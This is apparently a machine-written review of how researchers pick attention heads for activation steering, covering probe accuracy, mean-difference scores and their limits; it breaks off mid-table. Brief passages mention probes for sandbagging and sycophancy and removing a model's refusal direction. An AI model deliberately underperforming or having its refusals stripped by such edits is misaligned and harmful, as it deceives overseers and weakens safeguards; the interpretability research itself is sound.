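# Criteria for choosing which attention heads to intervene on in language models

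## Attention heads, interventions and the selection problem

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes its output in layers, and each layer contains attention heads, which work in parallel and carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers can change a model's behaviour without retraining it by altering the outputs of some heads while the model runs, for instance to make its answers more truthful or less flattering. This is a form of steering, which means changing a model's activations (its internal numerical states) to change what it does. A model has hundreds or thousands of heads and a typical method edits a few dozen, so the method needs a criterion for choosing them. Usually this is a head score, a number calculated for each head. The method ranks the heads by score and selects the top K.

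### What an attention head computes

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. The vector starts as a numerical encoding of the token. Each layer consists mainly of attention heads and a feed-forward block, and every head and block adds a vector to the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the total into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and a layer affects later layers only through what it adds to the stream.

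At token position $i$, a head first takes the residual-stream vector $x_j$ at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ and multiplies it by a value matrix $W_V$. It then forms a weighted average of the results:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

The weight $A_{ij}$ sets how much position $i$ draws on position $j$. To get the weights, the head computes a query vector from $x_i$ and a key vector from each $x_j$, takes their dot products, divides by the square root of the head's dimension, and applies a softmax so that the weights sum to one. The query and key matrices determine where the head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what it passes on.

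The vector $z$ is the head output, and it is where most of the edits discussed below take place. It has not yet reached the residual stream. Textbook accounts stack the outputs of all $H$ heads in a layer into one long vector and multiply that by a single output matrix $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues show that one can equally cut $W_O$ into blocks, one per head, and add up the products. With $l$ for the layer, $h$ for the head and $m^l$ for the output of the feed-forward block, the layer's update is

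$$x^{l+1} = x^l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{l,h} z^{l,h} + m^l$$

Each head therefore makes a separate contribution, $W_O^{l,h} z^{l,h}$, and an experimenter can alter one without changing the others in that layer. Because an edit to $z^{l,h}$ reaches the residual stream through the slice $W_O^{l,h}$, it can move the stream in at most as many independent directions as $z^{l,h}$ has dimensions. In a model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream and 32 heads per layer, that limit is 128.

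A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads to intervene on. Testing them one at a time is feasible. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports interventions on each of 1,024 heads separately, for nine tasks. But there are about $5 \times 10^{60}$ ways to choose 32 heads from 1,024, far too many to test, which is largely why researchers use scores to select heads.

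Many methods avoid the problem by editing whole layers. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) prefer to edit heads because changing only the relevant ones interferes less with the model's other behaviour. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) add in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* that heads move information between tokens, which makes them suitable for steering properties spread over a long response, such as whether it is in verse.

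### The edits

The commonest steering edit adds a vector to the head output:

$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is a direction in the head's own space and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. The intervention uses the same $v$ for every input, usually at every token the model generates.

Scaling makes the existing output larger or smaller:

$$z \leftarrow (1 + a)\, z$$

Setting $a = 0$ leaves the head's output unchanged, and setting $a = -1$ makes it zero. The factor may be a single number or a vector with one entry for each component of $z$, as in *LOFIT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024). Scaling by a single number cannot introduce a direction that the head's output lacks, but adding a vector can.

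Ablation replaces the head output with a constant, either zero or the head's average output $\bar z$ over some reference inputs:

$$z \leftarrow 0 \quad \text{or} \quad z \leftarrow \bar z$$

Zeroing a head's output and replacing it with its mean can give different results. Using the mean removes only the part that varies from one input to another. Zeroing also removes whatever the head adds on every input, which later layers may depend on.

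Activation patching replaces the output on one input, $x$, with the output of the same head on another input, $x'$:

$$z(x) \leftarrow z(x')$$

Everything else in the run on $x$ stays the same up to that head, and the later layers then recompute their outputs. The head's indirect effect is the resulting change in an output measure, such as the probability of a given answer.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same operation can serve for diagnosis or for control. A researcher may ablate a head to learn what it does, or because they want the model to behave as it does without that head. Researchers often score heads with one kind of edit and then intervene with another.

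### Contrastive inputs and the difference-in-means vector

Both patching and the usual choice of $v$ rely on contrastive inputs, which differ in the target property and, ideally, in little else. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues use pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as a request for instructions to plant a bomb, which the model should refuse, and one to plant a flower, which it should answer. Li and colleagues combine each question with true answers and with false ones. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) sorts mathematics problems by whether the model got them right, which gives two contrasting sets but no matched pairs.

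Let $D^+$ be the inputs with the property and $D^-$ those without it. The difference-in-means vector for a head is

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} z(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} z(x)$$

*From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces this approach to Turner and colleagues, who in 2023 subtracted the activations of contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", and to Rimsky and colleagues, who in 2024 averaged over many examples to get a more robust vector. Averaging removes the peculiarities of single examples but not systematic differences between the two sets, so if the truthful answers are also longer, $v$ partly encodes length. The formula also does not specify the token position at which to record $z$. Li and colleagues use the last token of the question and answer together, while Dutta and colleagues use the last token of the prompt, before the model has produced anything.

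The length of the step needs a decision too. Dutta and colleagues observe that a fixed shift is not comparable across heads, because heads differ in the scale of their activations. Suppose that one head's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.1 along its direction and another's have a standard deviation of 2. A step of length 1 pushes the first head ten standard deviations from its usual range and the second only half of one. To even this out, they and Li and colleagues reduce $v$ to a unit vector $\theta = v / \lVert v \rVert$, measure the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the projections of $z$ onto $\theta$, and apply

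$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\, \sigma\, \theta$$

$\alpha$ is then measured in standard deviations, and the same value can be used for all the chosen heads. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues instead add a multiple of the raw difference between the two class means, so heads with a larger difference get a larger shift. Two methods can therefore select the same heads but intervene on them differently.

Since $W_O^{l,h}$ is linear, each edited head adds the fixed vector $\alpha\, W_O^{l,h} \sigma \theta$ to the residual stream. Li and colleagues note that the edits in a layer sum to one constant vector, which can be added to the layer's bias term with almost no extra computation at inference. Later layers are nonlinear, so the effect on behaviour is hard to predict from the edit alone.

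### Score, select, edit, measure

Most methods score every head, edit the top K, then measure the target behaviour and any damage to other abilities. In Yin and colleagues' general formulation of scoring and editing, a function $S(l,h)$ assigns a score to head $h$ in layer $l$, the K highest-scoring heads form a set $T$, and each head in $T$ receives its own vector. In inference-time intervention, the method of Li and colleagues, $S$ is the accuracy of a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a label from the head's output. In LoFiT, the localized fine-tuning method of Yin and colleagues, $S$ is the size of a learned scaling factor.

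The score does not determine K or $\alpha$. Li and colleagues say they have no theoretical argument for the best values and find them by a sweep. This complicates comparisons between scores, because the result also depends on the vector, the number of heads and the strength. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues separate "where to steer" from "how to steer" by combining each way of ranking heads with several kinds of edit and a grid of strengths.

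It is as important to measure an intervention's damage as its success, since a strong enough intervention can produce almost any behaviour while making the text incoherent. Li and colleagues track the model's prediction loss on ordinary web text and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its next-token probabilities before and after the edit, which is zero if the probabilities are unchanged. They also multiply the rate of truthful answers by the rate of informative ones, because a model that answered every question with "I have no comment" would never say anything false. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) study edits to stored facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and check whether an edit also changes the model's answers about related subjects. After an edit to a fact about Paris, for example, the model's answer about Marseille should stay the same.

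### Three questions a score may answer

A high score may be evidence on any of three questions:

1. Does the head carry the information?
2. Does the model use it?
3. Does this particular edit, at this head, change behaviour as wanted?

A head carries information about a property if one can recover the property from $z$. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on vision-language-action models for controlling robots, distinguishes weak from strong decodability. A property is weakly decodable if a probe works on inputs like those it was trained on, and strongly decodable if the same probe still works after a deliberate change to the input factors that determine the property. For example, a probe that had learned answer length instead of truthfulness could pass the weak test but fail the strong one.

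Information can be readable in a model's activations without affecting its output. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such representations epiphenomenal. Dutta and colleagues add that a difference-in-means vector exists for every head, even if the head's output has no effect on the generated text. Ablation and patching test more directly whether the model uses the information in a head, because they change the head's output and record the effect.

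It is tempting to go straight from carrying to editing. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) names the assumption behind that step, "direction generalization": a direction that is good for reading a property is also good for writing it. Nothing in the definition of a probe guarantees this. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, show what else has to hold. Let $p$ be the model's next-token distribution, $r_c$ a vector that marks the tokens expressing a concept $c$, and $J$ the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. For a small step $v$, the change in the total probability of the concept's tokens is approximately

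$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r_c)\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r_c, Jv)$$

where $\sigma_p$ and $\mathrm{Corr}_p$ are the standard deviation and the correlation over the vocabulary, weighted by $p$. The first factor, capacity, is the amount by which the step moves the logits at all. Responsiveness, the second, is close to zero when the concept's tokens have almost no probability in the current context, or almost all of it. The correlation, which they call alignment, records whether the right logits move, and if it is negative the edit suppresses the concept it was meant to promote. Shafran and Geva work with the activations of whole layers, but the algebra is the same for a single head output. Both $J$ and $p$ change from prompt to prompt, so the same edit at the same head can help on one input and do nothing on the next.

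Editing an activation can also change a model's behavior even if the model does not normally use that activation. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes an activation that has the same value on every input. Patching it from one run into another changes nothing, so its patching score would be zero, but setting it to a value that no input produces might still steer the model. A successful edit therefore does not prove that the model normally works through the edited quantity. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) says that steering identifies a control handle, and that the claim that the model represents the concept needs further evidence. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, test whether a model computes from the edited value. They train models to track a state through a sequence of moves, edit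 the internal record of the state, and check whether the model applies the next move to the edited state. If the edit merely biased the model toward some answer, the output would not change with the next move in this way.

A criterion for choosing where to intervene should be judged by how well it identifies heads where edits work. It may reveal a good deal about how a model works and still be a poor guide to where to steer it. Successful edits at the chosen heads are not enough to validate the criterion. Hase and colleagues note that such success doesn't show whether the edit works in proportion to the score, or whether it would have worked as well or better elsewhere. The informative test compares the top K heads with K heads chosen by another score or at random, using the same kind of edit and tuning its strength with equal care for each set.

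### The families of score

The scores in use differ in what they require:

| Family of score | Labels or targets | Contrastive pairs | Gradients through the model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-probe accuracy | A label for each input | No | No | A small classifier per head |
| Size of activation difference | Labels that split the inputs in two | Helpful | No | No |
| Ablation | An output measure | No | No | No |
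| Activation patching | An output measure | Yes | No | No |
| Attribution patching (gradient estimate of patching) | An output measure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Direct contribution to the output | Target tokens | No | No | No |
| Learned scalings and gates | Task text or answers | No | Yes | A multiplier per head |

Selecting heads sometimes requires less labelling than the table suggests. *Causal Head Gating* (2025), for instance, fits its multipliers by next-token prediction on any dataset, with no separate target labels. Probe accuracy and activation differences are evidence about what information a head carries, while ablation and patching are evidence about what the model uses. Learning a scaling factor for each head comes closer to testing an intervention, but it tests multiplication, and researchers may later add a vector to the selected heads instead.

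## Linear-probe accuracy

Inference-time intervention (ITI; Li et al., 2023) ranks heads by linear-probe accuracy and is the baseline for many later selection methods.

### How ITI ranks heads

The examples come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question has on average 3.2 true answers and 4.1 false ones, which gives 5,918 labelled pairs of question and answer. The method then has four steps:

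1. Run the model on each question and answer together, and record every head's output $z$ at the last token.
2. Split the examples at random, four to one, into a training set and a validation set. For each head, fit a logistic classifier $p(\text{true} \mid z) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot z)$ on the training set.
3. Rank the heads by the accuracy of their classifiers on the validation set.
4. At the top K heads, add the scaled difference-in-means vector to $z$ for every token the model generates.

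Inference-time intervention (ITI) uses the probe only to pick the heads, and the vector comes from the class means. On LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023 with 1,024 heads, many probes did no better than chance (50%). The best one, on the 18th head of the 14th layer, reached 83.3%. Li and colleagues chose K = 48 heads and an intervention strength of α = 15 after a sweep. With 5% of the questions used for fitting, ITI raised the product of the truthful and informative rates from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting worked examples in the prompt did better, at 49.5%, and the two together reached 51.4%.

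Li and colleagues also tested whether selecting heads helped. They trained one probe on the outputs of all the heads together, and it reached 84.4% accuracy, barely more than the best single head. They also compared ordinary ITI with two alternatives, tuning the strength of each separately. One alternative edited every head. The other, point-wise selection, edited the vector components with the largest coefficients in the joint probe, regardless of which heads they came from. It edited as many components as the K chosen heads contain.

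| Where the edit applies | True × informative | True | Loss on web text | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 30.5% | 31.6% | 2.16 | 0 |
| All heads | 35.4% | 37.1% | 2.19 | 0.08 |
| Components with the largest coefficients | 39.2% | 55.3% | 4.01 | 1.95 |
| Top K heads by probe accuracy | 42.3% | 45.1% | 2.41 | 0.27 |

Point-wise selection produced the most truthful answers but nearly doubled the loss on ordinary text. Editing whole heads gave the best balance. These results from one old model are decent evidence for editing a few heads instead of all of them. They are much weaker evidence for choosing those heads by probe accuracy, because the comparison didn't include random heads or heads ranked by another score. The random control matters because in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), heads that separated the two classes well had no consistent advantage over random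 ones.

The joint probe and the probe on the best single head are almost equally accurate, so the other 1,023 heads add almost no linearly readable information to what that head carries. Some of them carry none, but others may carry the same information.

### From decoding to steering

Choosing heads by probe accuracy rests on an argument with three premises:

1. A classifier can decode the label from the head's output.
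2. Later layers read that information from this head.
3. Moving the head's output along the chosen direction changes behaviour in the intended way.

Validation accuracy measures only whether the label can be decoded, and a probe can score well by learning something that merely accompanies the label. In *The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 paper on probes that detect malicious requests, removing the most predictive words from the text lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the probes were now usually scoring harmless requests as more malicious than malicious ones. In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, also from 2026, filtering out text that gave the behaviour away lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points for probes that detect bias, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberate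 underperformance).

Neither paper is about choosing heads, but a head's probe can learn the same shortcuts. ITI would then favour the heads that best detect the wrong feature, and because the steering vector comes from the same examples, it could also push them toward that feature. In 2022, *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* had already shown that methods for deleting a concept from a model's representation could fail because they relied on a probe as a stand-in for the concept. They could leave the concept in place and, in the worst case, destroy the features the task needed.

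Even when a probe detects the right property in a head, the model may not use that head's copy of it. For example, when a model processes the claim that sugar makes children hyperactive, a component in layer 10 might add a vector to the residual stream that marks the claim as a myth. A head in layer 20 might then attend to that token and copy the mark into another direction of the stream. A probe on the layer-20 head can be as accurate as one on the original. But if the new direction doesn't affect the output of any later head, feed-forward block or the unembedding matrix, neither ablating the head nor steering along that direction will change the model's output.

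In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) tested how well probe accuracy predicts a head's effect on the model's output. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and pairs of safe and vulnerable programs covering five kinds of security flaw. For each flaw, they took the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, set each head's output to zero in turn, and measured the change in the model's preference for the safe program. The Spearman rank correlation between probe rank and this causal effect was between −0.072 and 0.023, which is essentially no relation. The head with the largest effect ranked between 64th and 249th by probe accuracy, depending on the flaw, so a method that edited the top 48 heads would have missed it every time.

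The experiment leaves out the other 768 heads, so it cannot show whether heads in the top quarter are more likely to matter than the rest. Zeroing one head at a time also understates the importance of heads that have backups. Still, probe rank did not predict causal effect within the top quarter, which is where ITI selects heads.

The direction of the edit can be wrong even at a head that the model uses. Li and colleagues compared several directions, again tuning the strength of each. The probe's own weight vector brought the product of truthful and informative rates to 34.8%, against 42.3% for the difference in means and 31.2% for a random direction. The direction that a classifier had learned for telling true from false was thus only a little better than a random one for steering. Some algebra suggests why. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$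 and means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, the best linear classifier has weights

$$\theta \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

Suppose a head's output has two uncorrelated components. The means for true and false answers differ by 1 in both, but the variance is 1 in the first component and 100 in the second. The probe's weights are then in the ratio 1 to 0.01. The probe gives little weight to the second component because it is noisy, even though the means differ there by just as much. If later layers depend on the second component, shifting the head's output along the probe's weights barely changes it.

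The effect of a well-chosen edit can also fade before it reaches the output. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model with probe weights at a single layer and tracked the effect with probes at later layers. The effect vanished within a few layers, and the model's behaviour did not change. The paper suggests the cause may be self-repair, in which later components compensate for a disturbance. Steering a range of layers made the effect last to the output. Sometimes an edit does harm. Dutta and colleagues found that ITI cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 40.8% to 23.6%.

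Yan and Yao's steering results support choosing heads by probe accuracy more than their correlations do. They added the same difference-in-means vector either at the heads with the best probes or at the heads with the largest causal effects. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets attackers run code in other users' browsers, steering the causal heads reduced the share of vulnerable programs from 54.9% to 17.6%, while steering the probe-ranked heads reduced it only to 52.9%. But steering the causal heads often broke the programs, so Yan and Yao also multiplied the share of correct programs by the share without the flaw. On this joint score, the probe-ranked heads did better for three of the five flaws. Averaged over all five, both selections scored 42.2%, compared with 32.3% without steering.

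That tie is tentative because Yan and Yao tuned the number of heads and the intervention strength on the test questions, of which there were only 51 to 70 per flaw. Their causal ranking also reorders heads that the probes had already shortlisted. Still, ranking by probe accuracy seems to have left out the heads with the most effect on the behaviour and selected others where a gentler edit did less damage.

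### When many heads pass the test

Probe accuracy often differs too little between heads to rank them. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen3-8B obey formatting rules, such as answering in lowercase, without stating the rule in the prompt. They found the heads and directions using pairs of prompts, one with the instruction appended and one without. A probe on nearly any head that attends to the extra words can distinguish such prompts. Between 643 and 745 of the 1,152 heads had perfect probe accuracy, but ITI edited only 48, so something other than accuracy, such as the order of the heads in a list, had to determine which ones.

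With ITI, 3.2% of responses then satisfied the rules, the same rate as without steering. Perfect probe accuracy therefore does not guarantee that steering will have any effect. The contrast did contain a usable direction, because methods that add a vector to the whole residual stream reached 38% to 39%. Those methods skip head selection but also edit a different part of the model, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the choice of heads.

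Many heads are likely to have similar probe accuracy, because once one layer has written a property into the residual stream, every head in every later layer can pick it up. *LocUS* (2026) maps probe accuracy for nine combinations of model and task and describes high accuracy as broadly distributed across heads and layers. *HalluTracer* (2026) reports that, for probes detecting hallucinations in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the standard deviation of the heads' AUROC within a layer was less than 8% of the mean. With scores that close, sampling error alone can change how the heads rank.

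The probes in *HalluTracer* also made largely the same predictions as each other. The average correlation between two heads in a layer was 0.65 to 0.75, and a layer's 28 or 32 heads carried the equivalent of only 3.5 to 5.7 independent signals, as measured by effective rank. A top-K list drawn from such a layer may therefore consist largely of heads that carry nearly the same signal. That is acceptable if the aim is to intervene on many similar heads at once, but it makes the ranking among them close to arbitrary.

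The number of heads that pass a fixed accuracy threshold can vary widely with the property being probed. Yan and Yao found that 960 of 1,024 heads had a probe accuracy of at least 65% for flaws in checking security certificates. For path traversal, where a program lets users access files they shouldn't, no head reached 65%, although probes on whole layers exceeded 70%.

### Stronger decoders

If a linear probe is too crude to tell heads apart, a better classifier might do it. Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention*, replaced the logistic classifier with a small neural network that has one hidden layer. They trained it on the average of each head's output over several final tokens instead of the last token alone, and they averaged over several tokens for the steering vector too. Their measure was MC1, the share of TruthfulQA questions on which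 the model gives the correct option the highest probability. On the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B it was 33.5% without steering, 36.4% with ITI and 50.2% with the full method. (Their text puts the relative gain over ITI at 16%, but these figures make it 38%.)

It is hard to tell how much of this came from finding better heads. With the new classifier but no multi-token averaging, MC1 was 40.8%, which is 4.4 points above ITI, but the edit also moved the model much further from the original (a KL divergence of 1.40, against 0.40 for ITI). Multi-token averaging with the old linear probe gave 43.0%, but averaging changes the steering vector as well as the head ranking.

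*DEAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *REAL*, uses a more elaborate decoder. For each head, it trains a vector-quantized autoencoder, which compresses the head's output into a short discrete code and reconstructs the output from it. The encoder produces a vector in eight segments, and the network replaces each segment with the nearest of 32 vectors in a learned codebook. An extra loss term pulls together the codes of examples with the same label. A second small network then learns which code sequences are typical of positive examples, such as truthful answers. If the head encodes the property, this network should assign new positive examples a higher probability than negative ones. The head's score is the AUROC of that probability on held-out examples.

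Zhan and colleagues applied ITI to the heads they chose and kept its difference-in-means vectors. They report an average relative improvement of 20% over ITI on TruthfulQA, though the seven MC1 gains in their table average about 30%. The largest gain, 81.5%, overstates the method's benefit because it comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where ITI had lowered MC1 from 40.2% to 24.5%. The new heads raised it to 44.4%, 4.2 points above the model without intervention.

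Zhan and colleagues' sweep over the number of heads is more persuasive. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, at a constant strength, editing the single top head gave 30.9% with the autoencoder's ranking and 27.3% with ITI's linear-probe ranking. Editing ten heads gave 37.6% and 31.4%. With all 1,024 heads, both methods scored 17.8%, as expected if they differ only in their ranking. So the autoencoder found better heads than the linear probe on this model. Zhan and colleagues did not compare its ranking with a causal ranking or with random heads. When they used their selected heads in LoFiT, which normally picks heads by learned scaling and then trains the vectors, the relative gain was only 2% to 4%.

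These results show that a better decoder can improve the choice of heads. But no decoder can show whether the model uses the information in a head's output, because every decoding score depends only on the joint distribution of the head output and the label, $P(z, y)$, and not on the later layers. Two heads with identical outputs get identical scores, even if the model uses only one of them.

A nonlinear decoder can also select heads that the edit cannot steer. Suppose a head's output is $+u$ or $-u$, equally often, when the answer is true, and zero when it is false. A network with a hidden layer can separate the two classes perfectly, so the head would top the ranking. But both class means are zero, so the difference-in-means vector is also zero, and adding it with ITI would change nothing. Real heads are unlikely to be so extreme, but in the plots of Zhan and colleagues, the raw outputs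 of their best head hardly separate true from false answers until they are quantized.

More powerful probes also fail to single out a few heads. Hoscilowicz and colleagues found truthfulness "much more diffused" across heads with their nonlinear probe than linear probes suggest. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) trained four-layer networks on each of a model's 960 heads to predict the gap between the model's confidence and whether it was right. It took 526 heads to account for 80% of the predictive signal. This fits a general point in the essay *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* that the more expressive a probe is, the more its success reflects the probe rather than the model. A strong enough probe will find the property in any head that carries a trace of it, which may be almost every head.

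### Removing the direction

To learn whether a model uses a direction that a probe can read, one has to intervene. In 2026 an independent researcher compared three uses of the same direction in the residual stream. With $x$ for the activation and $d$ for a direction of length one, they were:

- detecting the behaviour from the projection $x \cdot d$;
- steering against it by subtracting $\alpha d$;
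- silencing it by removing the component along $d$, that is, $x \leftarrow x - (x \cdot d)\,d$.

If the model depends on the direction, silencing it should make the behaviour less common. The researcher presented this as a test of necessity to complement steering, which shows only that pushing along the direction is sufficient to change behaviour. The experiments covered refusal and sycophancy in four model families, using directions found by both difference in means and logistic regression.

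In every case, steering reduced the behaviour steadily as $\alpha$ grew, but silencing often failed. On Llama-3, both directions silenced refusal, but only the difference in means silenced sycophancy. On Gemma-2, removing the regression direction reduced refusals, but removing the difference in means raised them by 3 percentage points. On Mistral-7B, the difference in means failed, and the regression direction failed at three of four training checkpoints. Detection AUROC on held-out data was reportedly at least 0.91 throughout, but the results also list 0.49, about chance, for the difference in means on Mistral-7B.

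The proposed explanation is that the difference in means mixes the direction the model uses with features that merely correlate with the label, such as formality or sentence length. To test this, the researcher removed the direction along which examples of the same class vary most and computed the difference in means again. On Gemma-2, silencing the corrected direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 points. The correction doesn't always help; for refusal on Llama-3, it weakened the effect.

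The researcher turned this into a rule that keeps the original vector if its cosine similarity with the corrected vector is at least 0.80, and otherwise uses the corrected one. The rule then silences the chosen direction and accepts it only if the 95% confidence interval for the change in behaviour lies wholly on the expected side of zero. It accepted a direction in 17 of 22 cases and raised an alarm in the other five, where no tested direction suppressed the behaviour. Since the 0.80 threshold came from the same data, how well the rule would work on other behaviours is unknown.

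In these experiments, high probe accuracy did not guarantee that the model depended on the direction. Yet steering succeeded even where silencing failed, so a failed silencing test is a poor reason to rule out a site for steering. A failed test also doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, since other components can rebuild what the edit removed. That problem would probably be worse for single heads than for the whole residual stream, because many other heads may carry the same information.

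## Size of the activation difference between contrastive inputs

One way to rank heads is by the distance between each head's average outputs on two contrasting sets of inputs. This is simpler than ranking by probe accuracy, which requires training a classifier for each head. Many steering methods already compute the difference between these averages to get the vector they add, so the score takes almost no extra computation.

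### Raw and normalised differences

The raw score is the length of the head's difference-in-means vector, $\lVert v \rVert$. It favours heads with large outputs, but the scale of a head's outputs is partly arbitrary. Multiplying a head's value matrix $W_V$ by 10 and dividing its output matrix $W_O^{l,h}$ by 10 leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. But it makes $z$, and therefore $v$, ten times as long, which could move the head from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

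A similar bias can arise between layers. Wang, Yang and Peng (2024), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, compared Llama-2-7B-chat's activations on right and wrong endings to short stories. The hidden states differed most in the later layers, especially the last. Residual stream vectors tend to get longer with depth because every layer adds to them, so the raw score could be higher in later layers even if earlier layers separated the endings just as well.

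One correction is to divide by the typical length of the head's output:

$$S_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \lVert z(x) \rVert}$$

Dividing the activation difference by the norm of the head's output removes the arbitrary scale, but it gives low scores to heads that output a large constant. Suppose one component of a head's output is always 100 and another is +1 for true answers and −1 for false ones. The relative difference is only about 0.02, even though the second component separates the classes perfectly.

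The other correction is to divide by the spread of the outputs along $v$. Let $s_+$ and $s_-$ be the standard deviations, within each class, of the projections of $z$ onto the unit vector $\theta = v/\lVert v \rVert$. Then

$$d = \frac{\lVert v \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, call this the discriminability index and write it $d'$.

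### The link with probe accuracy

Suppose the projections of the two classes follow normal distributions with equal variance, and the classes are equally common. The best cut-off lies halfway between the means, $d/2$ standard deviations from each, so the share of examples on the correct side is

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(d/2)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A separation of 1 gives 69% accuracy, 2 gives 84% and 3 gives 93%. The best head in ITI, at 83.3%, would have a separation of about 1.9.

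Under these assumptions, $d$ ranks heads in the same order as the accuracy of a threshold along $v$. It also keeps rising after accuracy reaches its maximum, so it could rank the hundreds of heads in RealControlBench whose probes are perfect. But when a probe already separates the classes perfectly, a wider gap between them is not evidence that the model uses the difference more.

A trained probe can beat a cut-off along $v$ because it can give less weight to noisy components. If both classes are normal with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear classifier has accuracy $\Phi(D/2)$, where

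$$D = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v} \;\ge\; d$$

$D$ can be much larger than $d$. In the earlier example of a head with two uncorrelated components, the class means differ by 1 in both, but the variances are 1 and 100. $D$ is then about 1.0 and $d$ about 0.2, so the probe is right 69% of the time and the cut-off 54%. The two scores are close when the outputs are about equally noisy in every direction.

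Small samples inflate the difference. Suppose a head has 128 uncorrelated output components, each with variance 1, and the classes do not differ. With 100 examples per class, sampling noise alone gives each component of $v$ a variance of 0.02, so $\lVert v \rVert$ is about $\sqrt{128 \times 0.02} = 1.6$. On the same examples $d$ is also about 1.6, which would imply 79% accuracy from a head that carries no information about the class. Estimating $v$ on one half of the examples and the separation on the other half avoids this.

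### What a large difference leaves open

Like probe accuracy, these scores depend only on the head's outputs, so they give no evidence about whether later layers use the difference. The difference may also come from something other than the target property, such as length or topic. Dividing by the spread doesn't rule this out, because a head's outputs can differ consistently between long and short answers.

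*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) shows how such a confound can affect steering. The researchers followed the ITI recipe on a task where identifiers stand for the possible answers, then changed which identifier stood for which answer. In the three models that met their inclusion criterion, steering pushed more strongly toward the answer positions used when extracting the vectors than toward the intended meaning.

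Balancing the contrastive inputs can remove a known confound from the activation difference. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice data in which the answer that shows the behaviour is option A as often as option B. The effect of the letter then cancels out in the difference between the class means, but confounds that were not balanced remain.

### Predicting which behaviours and layers respond

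Most tests of these scores compare behaviours or layers instead of heads. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relation between the size of the raw difference and the quality of steering across 50 behaviours. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues found that the two classes were well separated along $v$ in the most steerable datasets and overlapped in the least steerable ones. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reports that this separation, measured relative to the spread, predicts steerability across 36 datasets. These results favour dividing the difference by the spread, although the studies covered different behaviours and measured success differently.

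Hundia and colleagues used $d$ to choose a layer. They steered three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters toward five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths took 110 runs for each behaviour and model. Steering only at the layer with the largest $d$ took five runs and, on multiple-choice questions, achieved a median of 83% of the improvement found at the best layer. Trying the three layers with the largest $d$ raised this to 97%.

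When the models wrote free text, the result depended on where the researchers recorded the activations:

| Activations recorded | Top layer | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

The last row is closest to ITI, which records head outputs at the end of the question and answer. Hundia and colleagues did not compare the top layers with random ones. Neighbouring layers often respond similarly to steering, so three random layers might also recover much of the gain.

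### Tests on attention heads

Wang and colleagues' method, SADI, finds the K elements whose activations have the largest raw mean difference between right and wrong answers and multiplies those activations by $1 + \delta$. They applied it to attention heads in Llama-2-7B-chat, then repeated the experiment with randomly chosen elements as a control. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

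| Task | No edit | Random choice | Largest differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | 70.8 | 72.4 | 78.8 |
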